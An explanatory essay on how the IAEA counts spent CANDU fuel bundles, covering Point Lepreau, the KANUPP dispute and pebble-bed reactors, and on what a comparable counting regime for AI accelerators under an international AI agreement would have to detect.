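Even complete agreement shows only how many irradiated objects left the core and reached the pool, not what happens to them later. At Point Lepreau, inspectors also checked the spent fuel in the pool with an underwater television camera every July.

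### The operator's legal duties

Canadian law requires operators to report problems with the instruments. Under Justice Canada's *General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations* (2000), a licensee must immediately make a preliminary report to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission if it learns of a broken seal, unauthorised interference with safeguards equipment, an interruption in the equipment's operation, or its theft, loss, damage or sabotage. A full report is normally due within 21 days and must give the time and place, the probable cause, any effects on national and international security, and the licensee's response.

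The duty covers accidents as well as deliberate acts. If a contractor cuts a cable by mistake, the operator has to report it, which gives inspectors an explanation to check against the gap in the data. The regulations also require licensees to report mistakes in their records within 21 days, with some exceptions for errors that could not reasonably be expected to cause harm.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy* adds requirements that apply once a facility's licence includes them. The operator has to install the equipment or help the IAEA install it, supply the services the equipment needs and take measures to prevent tampering. The operator may not interrupt the equipment or break a seal unless the commission asks it to. Operators might not have to report brief losses of power or data connection, because most safeguards equipment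 can tolerate them, but under the guidance they should ask when unsure.

These rules are most useful against carelessness and misconduct by an operator or its employees. They protect less against diversion by the state itself, which is the main case safeguards exist for, because the reports go to that state's own regulator. The IAEA therefore still needs evidence of tampering that does not depend on anyone reporting it.

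### Using live plant data as a further check

Whitlock and Trask's proposed comparison of predicted and observed refuelling is part of a wider idea they called operational transparency. The IAEA already has access to a CANDU station's operating data, but in practice it looks at them only when something seems wrong. Under the proposal, it would receive the data continuously, including neutron intensity across the core, pressures, temperatures, and the positions of the fuelling machines and of the devices that control the reaction. IAEA software, at the station or in Vienna, would reduce hundreds of signals to perhaps fewer than ten indicators, each warning of a significant departure from normal operation.

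They thought the existing method of monitoring fuel as it enters and leaves the core was adequate for CANDU reactors. They were mainly concerned about newer designs, such as molten-salt and pebble-bed reactors, whose fuel does not suit item-by-item accounting. A CANDU station would be a good place to develop the technique because its behaviour is well understood and its fuelling machines already record their movements digitally.

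Whitlock and Trask concede that authentication is a problem, because the data would come from the operator, inside the state that the agency is checking. A secure connection to Vienna would prevent changes in transit but would not show that the original readings were genuine.

Whitlock and Trask suggest two remedies. One is to check the signals against each other. Refuelling a channel affects many measurements in related ways, so anyone falsifying the data would have to keep them all consistent. That is harder, but the operator is well placed to predict how the measurements are related, and Whitlock and Trask say the IAEA's software would be essentially similar to the operator's. The comparison is more convincing when it includes the core discharge monitor, because the IAEA controls that instrument.

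The other remedy is to add a time stamp and a unique, changeable signature to each signal at its source, so that nobody could substitute recorded or invented data. The authenticated VIFM detector uses the same idea, but here the IAEA would have to apply it to hundreds of instruments that the operator uses to run the reactor.

The agency does rely on operator-owned instruments elsewhere. At one type of plant that processes plutonium powder, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors and shares its use with inspectors under authentication measures. Those detectors measure nuclear material directly, whereas most of the signals in Whitlock and Trask's proposal come from equipment that controls a running reactor. Any hardware added to that equipment would also have to avoid interfering with safe operation.

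## How well has automated bundle counting worked?

The IAEA has used bundle counters at CANDU stations since the 1980s, but it does not seem to have published how often they miss bundles or record false counts. Figures for how long the counters are out of service are also hard to find in the open literature. The agency could probably work out these figures, since its inspectors regularly compare the counts with operators' records, but it has a security reason to keep them private.

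Tests and trials do not fill the gap, because the abstracts by Allen and Stirling on the 1979 prototype and by Ironside and Gordon on the Bruce B retrofit give no error rates, and neither does the report on the Bruce A trial. The one hint of poor performance is that the IAEA's older software had trouble at stations with fuel separators, but this concerned the core discharge monitor and is little guide to how well the simpler counter at the bay works.

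### What a good record could prove

Some arithmetic shows how much the IAEA could learn from its own files. Suppose a counter misses each passing pair of bundles with probability *p*. The chance that it misses none of *N* pairs is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

The chance of recording *N* pairs without a miss falls to about 5% when the miss rate *p* is 3 ÷ *N*. If a counter has recorded *N* pairs without a miss, its true miss rate is therefore probably below 3 ÷ *N*. A CANDU 6 discharges about 2,900 pairs a year at full power, so a year without a miss would put the likely upper limit at about 0.1%. At that rate, the counter would miss about three pairs a year, or six bundles, which together contain about a twentieth of a significant quantity of plutonium.

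One year of data from one reactor would thus be enough to show that random misses are unimportant, if the operator's records were accurate. But a diverter would choose when to take bundles, and the best time would be while the counter was down, so downtime matters more than the average error rate. A counter that is down for one week a year is available 98% of the time, but in that week the reactor discharges about 112 bundles, or roughly one significant quantity.

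After such an outage, inspectors have to find out what happened during the gap, which can be much more work than reading the counter's log.

### The IAEA's account in 1987

Eight years after Allen and Stirling's prototype, most CANDU reactors had bundle counters, one for each port through which spent fuel enters the bay, according to *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer*, a 1987 conference paper on the IAEA's use of the instrument. Its abstract concludes that inspection, unattended surveillance and bundle accountancy together allow "the detection and deterrence of spent fuel diversion". The abstract gives no figures for errors or downtime.

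The conclusion applies to the whole combination, so it does not show how much the counter contributes. How quickly an event is detected also depends on when someone reads the record, which could be almost three months later if visits are quarterly.

The IAEA put counters in most CANDU reactors within eight years, and paid to fit them at a station that had made no provision for them. This suggests that its staff thought the counters worked, but it isn't conclusive, because the agency had few alternatives. It could not open a CANDU core and count the fuel, and posting inspectors at every port around the clock would have been very expensive.

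### Point Lepreau in 2000

Hadfield and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of bundle counters in routine use. They worked for the station and the Canadian regulator, so they knew the equipment first-hand, but neither organisation was neutral about it.

The original plan for Point Lepreau called for radiation-hardened cameras inside the vault to monitor both faces of the reactor, and bundle counters at the entrances to the spent fuel bay to record what arrived. The vault cameras failed early, and the IAEA had to reconsider how to monitor the core. It eventually expected to install core discharge monitors together with new vault cameras, but in 2000 the station had neither.

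In the meantime, the agency had to infer the core's contents by subtraction. Only the cameras and yes/no monitors on the other exits could have detected an undeclared discharge that bypassed the pool.

Inspectors made four interim visits a year. At each one, they compared the bundle counter's records with the station's and checked that the reactor was critical, meaning it was sustaining a chain reaction. Each comparison in effect tested the counter as well as the operator, but Hadfield and colleagues do not report the results.

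Every July, the IAEA also took a physical inventory at Point Lepreau and all other nuclear facilities in Canada at the same time, which made it harder for one site to cover a shortage by borrowing fuel from another. At Point Lepreau, this took two IAEA inspectors and one officer from the regulator three or four days, plus about as much time again from station staff, for a total of roughly 18 to 24 person-days.

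The IAEA still had to service the automatic bundle counters every quarter, which required escorts and a good deal of time in controlled radiation areas. By 2000, the station was having the counters connected by permanent cable to recording and analysis equipment in a dedicated safeguards room. Inspectors would then be able to review the data without going near the detectors, and the system could send it directly to the agency's offices in Toronto or Vienna.

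Hadfield and colleagues describe only the vault cameras as having failed outright. They do not mention a bundle counter failing, which is mildly encouraging, but a general paper about safeguards at the station might not list every breakdown.

Most of the labour went into safeguarding the transfer of spent fuel to dry storage, which no installed instrument could do. Hadfield and colleagues call this the most labour-intensive safeguards activity at the station. If a single inspector spent 60 working days there over a summer, that would be about eight times the inspector time spent by the IAEA on the annual inventory. The station also could not schedule transfers freely, because an inspector had to be present.

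The Embalse CANDU station in Argentina was already developing an alternative with the IAEA and the United States that used radio transmitters and remote monitoring. Point Lepreau and the Canadian regulator were considering something similar. So automatic counting at the bay had worked well enough that the people involved wanted to extend unattended monitoring to the next stage of fuel handling.

### The dispute over KANUPP

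The IAEA's most serious public difficulty with a CANDU reactor began in 1980 at the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) in Pakistan. The plant, a 137 MW reactor supplied by Canada, had no bundle counters. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the plant was under IAEA safeguards as a condition of the sale.

Spector (1984), in *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, explains how the agency had been able to check the fuel. All of it came from Canada, so the IAEA knew how many bundles there should be:

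fresh bundles in store + bundles in the core + spent bundles in the pool = bundles received from Canada

In September 1980, Pakistan announced that it could make its own fuel, and it did not let the IAEA monitor the factory. The equation was then no longer enough, because Pakistan could put an undeclared bundle of its own into the reactor and take it out again without changing any of the four numbers. KANUPP could refuel while running, so it did not have to shut down to do this.

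The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax*, published in late 1981, describes the existing equipment as modified Minolta movie cameras that photographed the storage pool and a decontamination bay every eight to ten minutes. In the Bruce A trial, two pushes from one channel were nine minutes apart. Cameras this slow could show that the scene at the pool had changed between pictures, but they could easily miss a quick movement and could not count bundles passing through a port.

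The IAEA asked for more cameras, including some to watch the area where staff maintained the fuelling machine, since someone could have removed fuel there. It also wanted existing cameras moved, the trays in the pool stacked differently, more frequent inspections and permission to take film back to Vienna. According to the newspaper, the agency most wanted bundle counters. These counters were new and still being tested in Canada.

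Pakistan objected that it had kept to its safeguards agreement and that India, which also made its own fuel, was not under the same pressure. IAEA officials replied that India would accept stricter measures only if Pakistan did. Pakistan also argued that cameras in the maintenance area should not disrupt normal work, and that film taken out of the country might reveal industrial secrets. Munir Khan, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme, denied that the plant was irradiating fuel for short periods to make plutonium.

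The main events were as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1976 | Canada stops supplying fuel |
| September 1980 | Pakistan announces that it can make its own |
| September or October 1981 | Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, tells its board that he can no longer vouch for the existing monitoring |
| October 1981 | Inspectors visit and repeat the request for bundle counters, and Pakistan reportedly refuses |
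| Late 1981 | Pakistan has accepted some cameras, radiation dosimeters and extra inspections, and agrees to discuss bundle counters |
| November 1982 | Pakistan agrees to most of the new equipment |
| March 1983 | The IAEA considers itself able to safeguard the reactor properly again |

The two accounts of Eklund's statement differ. The Christian Science Monitor dates it to 17 September 1981 and reports that Eklund named no country, but that people at the meeting understood Pakistan to be the main target. Spector dates it to October and describes it as a finding specifically about KANUPP, the first of its kind in the agency's history. Eklund may have spoken twice, or one account may have the date wrong.

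It is also unclear whether bundle counters were part of the settlement. Before the negotiations ended, the newspaper reported that Pakistan would only "consider" them. Spector writes that Pakistan eventually accepted most of the equipment but does not say which items. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the IAEA thought it needed bundle counters, but it does not show how accurately they counted.

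The cameras do have a poor record here. Spector cites reports from September 1981 that American officials were looking into a high failure rate of surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. Heat and humidity were at least part of the trouble, since one measure Pakistan accepted was putting silica gel, a drying agent, in the cameras.

The IAEA lacked adequate assurance about KANUPP for about 30 months, ten times as long as its deadline for detecting diverted plutonium in spent fuel. In normal operation, the reactor would have produced 24 kg of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, or about 60 kg (seven and a half significant quantities) over that period. Spector argues that the risk was much smaller because the reactor reportedly ran only intermittently until September 1982, the fuel factory made only trivial amounts of fuel, and the existing safeguards still covered some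 diversion routes. He thinks Pakistan probably did not divert enough plutonium for more than one or two devices, if it diverted any.

Later figures from the operator's side fit this estimate. *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities*, by Shabbir of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, describes 1978 to 1983 as the leanest period in the plant's history because of the embargoes. The Commission loaded four Pakistani-made bundles as a final test, and the first came out in 1984. But these figures cover only declared fuel, so they cannot rule out the undeclared bundles that worried the IAEA.

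The plant soon came to rely much more on Pakistani fuel. By June 1999 it had discharged 15,863 bundles, of which 9,151, or 58%, were made in Pakistan. Adding up Canadian shipments would not have helped account for any of the Pakistani bundles.

KANUPP also shows that safeguards designed around one set of facts may need new equipment when the facts change. The IAEA knew in September 1980 what had changed, but it took more than two years to get Pakistan's agreement to most of what it wanted. (The newspaper's account of the talks relies partly on unnamed officials who hoped that publicity would help, and its sources' fear that Pakistan could explode a device by the end of 1982 did not come true.)

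### Counting again under water

If a bundle counter at a CANDU 6 stopped for three months at full power, about 1,450 bundles could enter the pool unrecorded. The IAEA would know that there was a gap, but to find out how many bundles had arrived, it would have to count the fuel in the pool:

bundles that arrived = bundles in the pool now − bundles there at the last verification + bundles that have left since

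Suppose the pool held 20,000 bundles at the last verification and holds 21,100 now, and 340 have gone to dry storage since. That means 1,440 bundles have arrived. If the operator declared 1,456, then 16 are missing, which is how many come out in two channel visits.

Inspectors can skip any stack whose seals are intact. Fuel that arrived during the gap or whose seal has failed is harder to check, because it sits on trays in tall stacks and examining the bottom tray means lifting off all the others first.

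In *Verification of CANDU-Type Spent Fuel Bundles Without Fuel Movement* (1988), Arlt, Madueme and colleagues at the IAEA describe that method as highly intrusive and "an extreme burden" for both the agency and the state, because of the time, effort and money it takes. They proposed leaving the fuel in place and counting the bundles in the stack with optical equipment. Radiation detectors would then check that the bundles had the characteristics of spent fuel, because a dummy bundle can look the same as a real one.

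Initial tests showed that both steps were possible without moving the fuel. The radiation check could confirm that an object was spent fuel but did not measure how much plutonium it contained.

Two years later, engineers had built a machine for the pool at Bruce B, where the stacks were 37 trays high, or about 4.9 m. *In-Situ Verifier for an Irradiated Storage Bay Fuel Bundle* (Arlt, Card and Healey, 1990) describes how a crane placed the machine on top of a stack. An operator at the side of the pool then steered a radiation-resistant zoom camera up, down and sideways to view each bundle without moving the bundles or trays. The machine had room for a radiation detector, but that was still under development, so at this stage the machine could identify bundles only by camera.

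According to Shabbir, KANUPP also joined an IAEA research programme that produced a verifier for CANDU fuel in stacked trays, which the agency adopted. In the late 1990s KANUPP stacked its trays 18 high with 11 bundles in each, or 198 bundles per stack. If all the fuel it had discharged by June 1999 was still in the pool, the pool held about 80 stacks. With the verifier, inspectors could check a stack in place, but checking the whole pool would still be a large job.

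A recount can show that a declared bundle never arrived, but it can't show that an undeclared bundle left the core during the gap and went somewhere else. To detect that, the IAEA needs a core discharge monitor that kept working during the gap, or evidence from the other exits.

The IAEA has a strong reason to pay for backup power, spare detectors and data on equipment health, because they cost far less than sending inspectors to look through stacks of fuel under several metres of water.

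### Effectiveness and cost

Whitlock and Trask wrote in 2011 that the IAEA considered CANDU reactors sufficiently safeguarded, and that these reactors tended to have more advanced and comprehensive safeguards than other commercial designs. CANDU reactors outside Canada had the same kinds of counting instruments at the core and the bay.

Whitlock and Trask report that remote monitoring and less frequent inspections had brought significant savings, both in verifying daily fuel movements and in transfers to dry storage. They give no figures for these savings or for the extra cost of safeguarding a CANDU reactor.

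The savings were greatest in countries with integrated safeguards, which Canada had and many other countries did not. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can inspect individual plants less often and at random times. It must first conclude that the whole country shows no sign of weapons-related activity. It does this with the help of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information and lets them take environmental samples.

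A state cannot use the plutonium in spent fuel without first separating it in a reprocessing plant, so a conclusion about the whole country can justify fewer visits to a reactor. Hadfield and colleagues expected that the IAEA might relax its detection deadline for transfers to dry storage if it became more confident that Canada had no secret reprocessing plant.

Random timing recovers some of what the agency gives up. Suppose that it replaces four fixed visits a year with a coin toss each quarter, and visits only on heads. It then makes two visits a year on average. If a diversion leaves evidence that lasts for a year, the chance that all four tosses come up tails and nobody visits is

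(1 ÷ 2)⁴ = 1 ÷ 16, or about 6%

With half the visits, inspectors still have a 94% chance of coming at least once during the year. But they have only a 50% chance of coming in the first quarter, so they are less likely to meet a three-month deadline. Data sent automatically to Vienna can make up for this, because the agency can notice a discrepancy without waiting for a visit.

Automated counting saves the IAEA the least travel in the countries it has the most doubts about, which are also where it most wants reliable counts. If it cannot draw the broader conclusion about a country, it has to keep a stricter inspection schedule at that country's CANDU reactors.

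People still have to review the results of remote monitoring. According to a 2021 paper by Alessandrello and colleagues, a large fraction of IAEA inspectors' verification activities concerned data from CANDU facilities. Some of the effort had moved from radiation areas to computer screens, which is safer and probably cheaper. In 2026 the agency was still seeking outside help to automate the review.

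### Pebble-bed reactors

Bundle counting is easier because a CANDU station handles a modest number of fairly large items. A pebble-bed reactor also refuels while running, but a large one holds hundreds of thousands of graphite fuel balls, each a little smaller than a tennis ball. The balls move slowly down through the core and come out at the bottom. The operator measures each one and either sends it back to the top or discards it.

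Whitlock and Trask call this a "quasi-process" flow, somewhere between separate items and a liquid. Nobody can follow each pebble through the core, so the operator knows roughly how pebbles behave on average, but not where a particular one is or exactly how long it has spent near the centre.

It might seem that counting errors would let a diverter take more plutonium from a pebble-bed reactor, but that need not be so. Suppose that 3,000 pebbles pass a counter every day, that each contains a tenth of a gram of plutonium, and that both this counter and one at a CANDU 6 miss one passage in a thousand:

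| Invented example | CANDU 6 | Pebble-bed reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per year | 2,900 pairs | about 1.1 million pebbles |
| Missed passages | about 3 a year | about 3 a day |
| Plutonium in the missed items | about 400 g a year | about 110 g a year |

The pebble counter's errors involve less plutonium, since it would take 80,000 of these pebbles to make up a significant quantity. But the CANDU inspector has about three discrepancies a year and can investigate each one, while the inspector at the pebble-bed reactor has about three a day, involving pebbles that look alike and may since have gone back into the core.

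That inspector would have to accept that the accounts never balance exactly, and judge whether the difference was too large to be normal error. A patient diverter could try to keep the difference small enough to pass as error. Inspectors at plants that handle powders and solutions already face this problem.

Whitlock and Trask mention one alternative that the IAEA was exploring: measuring the fuel in bulk with antineutrino detectors. A reactor emits enormous numbers of these particles as its fuel fissions, and they pass through any practical shielding. Their number and energies depend on how much fission occurs and in which isotopes, so a detector outside the core could help estimate how fast the reactor was consuming its fuel. It would not count pebbles, and a few missing ones would not visibly change the signal.

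## What would a counter of AI accelerators have to detect?

At a CANDU station, the IAEA wants to know whether any irradiated fuel has left the core without reaching the pool. Under an agreement that limited AI development, inspectors would similarly want to know whether a data center's declared accelerators are still in the building, and whether anyone has secretly brought in more.

### Why an agreement would need a count

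Most proposals for international agreements on AI rely on controlling hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators and only a few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into two parts: checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that methods for checking what a chip is doing apply only to monitored chips. Those methods therefore can't check accelerators that someone has moved out of a monitored building.

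Even if inspectors monitor nearly all the world's chips, the remainder can still pose a risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It also argues that, with current technology, inspectors must know where chips are before they can verify what the chips are doing.

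*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of the bookkeeping. An international body would monitor the factories that make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023), follow each chip to its final owner, and record the chip's unique number and owner in a directory. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random and ask to see them. This is item accountancy, as for fuel bundles, with the directory in place of the operator's fuel records.

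*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, six track chip production and five use tamper-proof cameras. The comparison has no category for an unattended counter at the door.

### Does any proposal copy the bundle counter?

None of the main proposals appears to use bundle counters as a model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest to mentioning them when it lists item counters among the equipment that the IAEA installs where it is unsafe for people to work. An appendix explains in detail how inspectors could verify accounts of AI chips, but it relies on inspections, cameras and perimeter portal continuous monitoring, a method from missile treaties.

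*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes the same method for data centers. Chips and other materials would enter and leave through portals that both sides monitor. Its precedent is START, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. Baker and Kulp's team does borrow from the IAEA, but it takes the agency's cameras and checks on building designs.

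Baker describes how the missile portals worked. At three factories, the other side stationed 30 monitors, who never went inside. A fence with sensors or cameras made sure that any object big enough to hold a banned missile left through one of a few exits, with advance notice. There the monitors looked at, measured, weighed and, if necessary, X-rayed the object.

This worked because missiles are so big that monitors could ignore anything a worker could carry and most of what a small van could carry. An accelerator fits in a backpack, so the equivalent portal at a data center would have to check almost everything and everyone.

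### A chip that is switched off gives no signal

Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. Spent fuel is an extreme case, and even one bundle would be hard to hide from a gamma-ray detector. By a rough calculation, 20 cm of lead around a bundle would weigh about two tonnes and weaken the gamma rays from newly discharged fuel by a factor of very roughly 100,000, but a sensitive detector nearby would probably still register what got through.

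A running accelerator draws power and gives off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or roughly a kilowatt for each chip and everything that supports it. But a chip carried through a door is switched off, so a counter there couldn't detect it by power or heat, and a cardboard box is enough to hide it. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because, from a distance, they look like other computers and have no notable physical attributes.

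Inspectors may also have to account for unpowered chips inside the building. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if states do not trust any method of monitoring what chips are doing, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors could not then check the chips' identity electronically, even though the agreement would depend on the chips staying where they were.

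False counts are also a bigger problem with accelerators. At a CANDU discharge port, a simple threshold can separate spent fuel from everything else. A counter at a data center's door would have to distinguish accelerators from ordinary processors, network switches, memory and power supplies, many of which arrive in metal cases much like those that hold accelerators.

### Chip, board, server or rack?

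A CANDU bundle is a natural item to count because it stays in one piece from the factory to the storage canister. Accelerators come in assemblies that technicians can take apart. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack that went on sale in 2025, holds 72 GPUs. They sit in 18 servers, which slide into the rack like trays. Each server holds four GPUs on two boards. This table shows what inspectors would have to count at an invented site with 1,000 such racks:

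| Item counted | Items at the site | Accelerators in each | Accelerators someone could remove without changing the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 1,000 | 72 | up to 72,000 |
| Server | 18,000 | 4 | up to 72,000 |
| Board | 36,000 | 2 | up to 72,000 |
| Chip | 72,000 | 1 | none |

The last column assumes that inspectors never look inside an item, so an empty rack still counts as a rack. A thief would probably take only part of what each rack holds. Taking one server from each of the 1,000 racks would remove 4,000 accelerators without changing the rack count.

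An agreement would have to define even the word "chip", because otherwise two honest parties could reach counts that differ by a factor of two. Each of these GPUs consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, so the same rack can be counted as 72 accelerators or 144. NVIDIA has counted both ways. In 2025 it announced the next generation of the rack as the NVL144, and later renamed it the NVL72.

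The choice of item also determines how often the counter has something to record. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At the same rate, the invented site would replace

72,000 × 0.0045 = 324 GPUs per year

or nearly one a day. A counter that recognised only whole racks would record none of these replacements. If technicians swapped whole boards instead of single GPUs, each repair would also send a working GPU out of the door along with the broken one. The replacement rate comes from older models of chip, so a newer site's could be quite different.

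Counting chips one by one is the most precise option and the most disruptive. The GPUs in a rack like this sit under cooling plates, so an inspector would have to shut down a server and open it to see them. Shavit guessed that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 a year, checking every chip at the invented site would take 72 inspectors a year.

Seals could reduce this work. Inspectors could open each server once, check its contents and seal it. They could then count servers or even racks, as long as the seals stayed intact, much as the IAEA counts sealed stacks of fuel in a pool. But every repair would break a seal, so at this site someone would have to check and reseal a server almost every day.

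### Ways in and out

Spent CANDU fuel is easier for inspectors to track because it is too radioactive to carry by hand and has to follow a fixed route past the IAEA's counters.

A full rack is the only data center item that comes close to this. It weighs well over a tonne, so moving it out requires handling equipment and a loading dock. But two people can carry one of its servers, and one person can carry a board. Servers and boards could leave by the loading dock, the staff entrance or an emergency exit. They could also go out in a contractor's toolbox, in a box of faulty parts being returned to the manufacturer, or with the packaging and scrap.

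A yes/no monitor is enough at a CANDU station's side openings because irradiated fuel should never pass through them. Accelerators regularly and legitimately pass through a data center's doors in both directions, as new stock, spares and returns, so a detector that showed only that one had passed would raise an alarm nearly every day.

Arrivals need as much attention as departures. If an operator smuggles in a thousand extra accelerators and installs them among the declared ones, they can use the site's power and cooling. Baker lists several places where an operator might hide extra chips at a declared site:

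- in plain sight among the declared chips in a server room
- in rooms that supposedly contain no chips
- in secret rooms
- in whichever part of the building inspectors have not reached yet, by moving the chips during the visit

Baker would address the last of these by posting inspectors at room exits as well as building exits. To guard against secret rooms, inspectors would check the building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

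An operator could also divert accelerators by reporting old chips as melted down and then selling them. Spent fuel can still trigger a detector on its way out, but a discarded accelerator gives no sign of whether it still works. Baker suggests having inspectors watch old chips being destroyed, or requiring owners to store them until they are obsolete.

The timing of the traffic would also differ. Spent fuel leaves a CANDU reactor at a fairly steady rate, while most of a data center's racks arrive within a few months and leave together years later, when the operator replaces them. In between, the traffic would be mainly repairs. Inspectors could attend the big deliveries, leaving the unattended equipment to count the small items, which are the hardest to recognise.

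### Watched doors and cameras

Cameras are the most obvious replacement for a radiation detector. A camera at the loading dock can record when a crate leaves, and one in the server room can show whether anyone has opened a rack. Data centers already have security cameras, though inspectors would probably want to install their own.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how to make such a system hard to fool. Every camera should be in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with it is recorded. Each should also hold a cryptographic certificate in its hardware to show that the pictures come from that device. They warn that an operator could use AI to replace a live feed with a synthetic one. One defence is to add laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, as in a system developed for nuclear sites. Someone would then have to fake two kinds of data at once.

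The cameras' main weakness is that they cannot show what is inside a closed box. If one films a technician wheeling out a crate said to hold failed power supplies, someone still has to open the crate to check that it doesn't hold accelerators. Cameras are therefore better for confirming that nothing has moved than for counting the items that have been moved.

The technology is ready or nearly ready. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated jointly monitored portals as highly feasible within two years, and thought that existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video inspection as relatively established but only moderately effective, and less effective than an in-person visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes in-person visits as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide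 continuous monitoring.

### Weighing and X-rays

The missile portals used scales and X-ray machines to check what was inside a container, and the same tools could check a crate at a loading dock. A scale compares an object with its declared weight. If a rack should weigh 1,400 kg and a server weighs 30 kg, a scale accurate to 0.1% would easily reveal that a server was missing:

1,400 kg × 0.001 = 1.4 kg of error

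Weighing would be much less useful for single accelerators. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram, which is within the margin of error. An operator could also replace whatever was missing with metal of the same weight. Weighing therefore works best as a cheap way to catch carelessness and large discrepancies.

An X-ray image gives more information. It can show the shapes of circuit boards and cooling plates inside a case, so it could quickly expose an empty server or a block of ballast. Distinguishing an accelerator from another large processor would be harder, especially behind thick copper, and an image could not show whether the chip worked. Companies might also object to images that revealed the layout of unreleased hardware.

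Customs and security staff have long used both methods on cargo. Nobody seems to have published a trial of either for counting accelerators. Baker's appendix calls for equipment that can detect chips in rooms that should have none, but does not identify any. A sensible first trial would be to X-ray servers with known contents, some with accelerators removed or replaced, and see how often the scanner operator counted the accelerators correctly.

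### Serial numbers and tags

Unlike a bundle counter, a serial number identifies a particular item, so inspectors can compare it with the registry and notice if someone has replaced one chip with another. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically as well as by eye. Shavit also suggests that operators wary of letting inspectors into the building could send the chosen chips to a neutral site, still in their servers but with the data storage removed.

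Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants allegedly shipped the real servers and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

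A counter that read labels at the door would have recorded those replicas as genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, then running a cryptographic check with the chip switched on.

Radio tags have a similar problem. A tag that responds to a radio reader at the door would come closest to making an accelerator behave like a fuel bundle, because it would give each accelerator a signal that a machine could count. But the signal would come from the tag, so someone could peel the tag off and leave it in the rack, or block the signal by wrapping the tagged accelerator in metal foil. Baker and colleagues mention unique identifiers that are hard to fake as a possible supplement to inspections. The IAEA already uses such identifiers in its seals, but a tag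 for accelerators would also have to survive heat and repairs, and break if anyone removed it.

### Cryptographic identity

Modern accelerators can identify themselves electronically. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the security features in NVIDIA's GPUs, describes how this works. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each GPU and issues a matching certificate. The check then goes as follows:

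1. The verifier's software obtains a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver software.
2. It checks that each certificate in the chain is valid, up to NVIDIA's own root certificate.
3. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, to produce a second key.
4. The GPU signs a report with that second key, and the verifier checks the signature.

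A box of ballast or a replica server with a copied sticker would fail, because neither has a valid key. If the operator has declared 72,000 accelerators, the verifier can expect 72,000 distinct valid answers.

The check works only on a chip that is switched on. Inspectors at a loading dock would need a test bench with power and cooling, and a liquid-cooled rack may not run until technicians connect it to the building's pipes. It would be more practical to check new chips just after installation and outgoing ones just before removal, and to use seals and cameras to track them between the rack and the door.

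A determined state might also extract the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that NVIDIA did not design these features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, who might use tools such as ion beams or laser microscopes. The copied key could then let a decoy respond in place of an accelerator that had left the country. Baker and colleagues add that rivals may not trust each other's chip suppliers, and that replacing insecure chips would be very costly. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

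Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a cryptographic key. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies slightly between GPUs and serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a different random number each time, which changes the race, so the owner cannot replay an earlier answer.

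Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with two random numbers and ten runs for each. They used eight runs as the reference and the other two as tests. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match of two. The result is promising, but the group was very small, and a registry might have to tell millions of GPUs apart. They also have not yet shown that the fingerprint stays the same after years of use, a change of temperature or even a restart.

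### Location verification

A valid answer shows that a chip exists somewhere, but a count at a site also has to establish that it is at that site. The time a chip takes to answer can help, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

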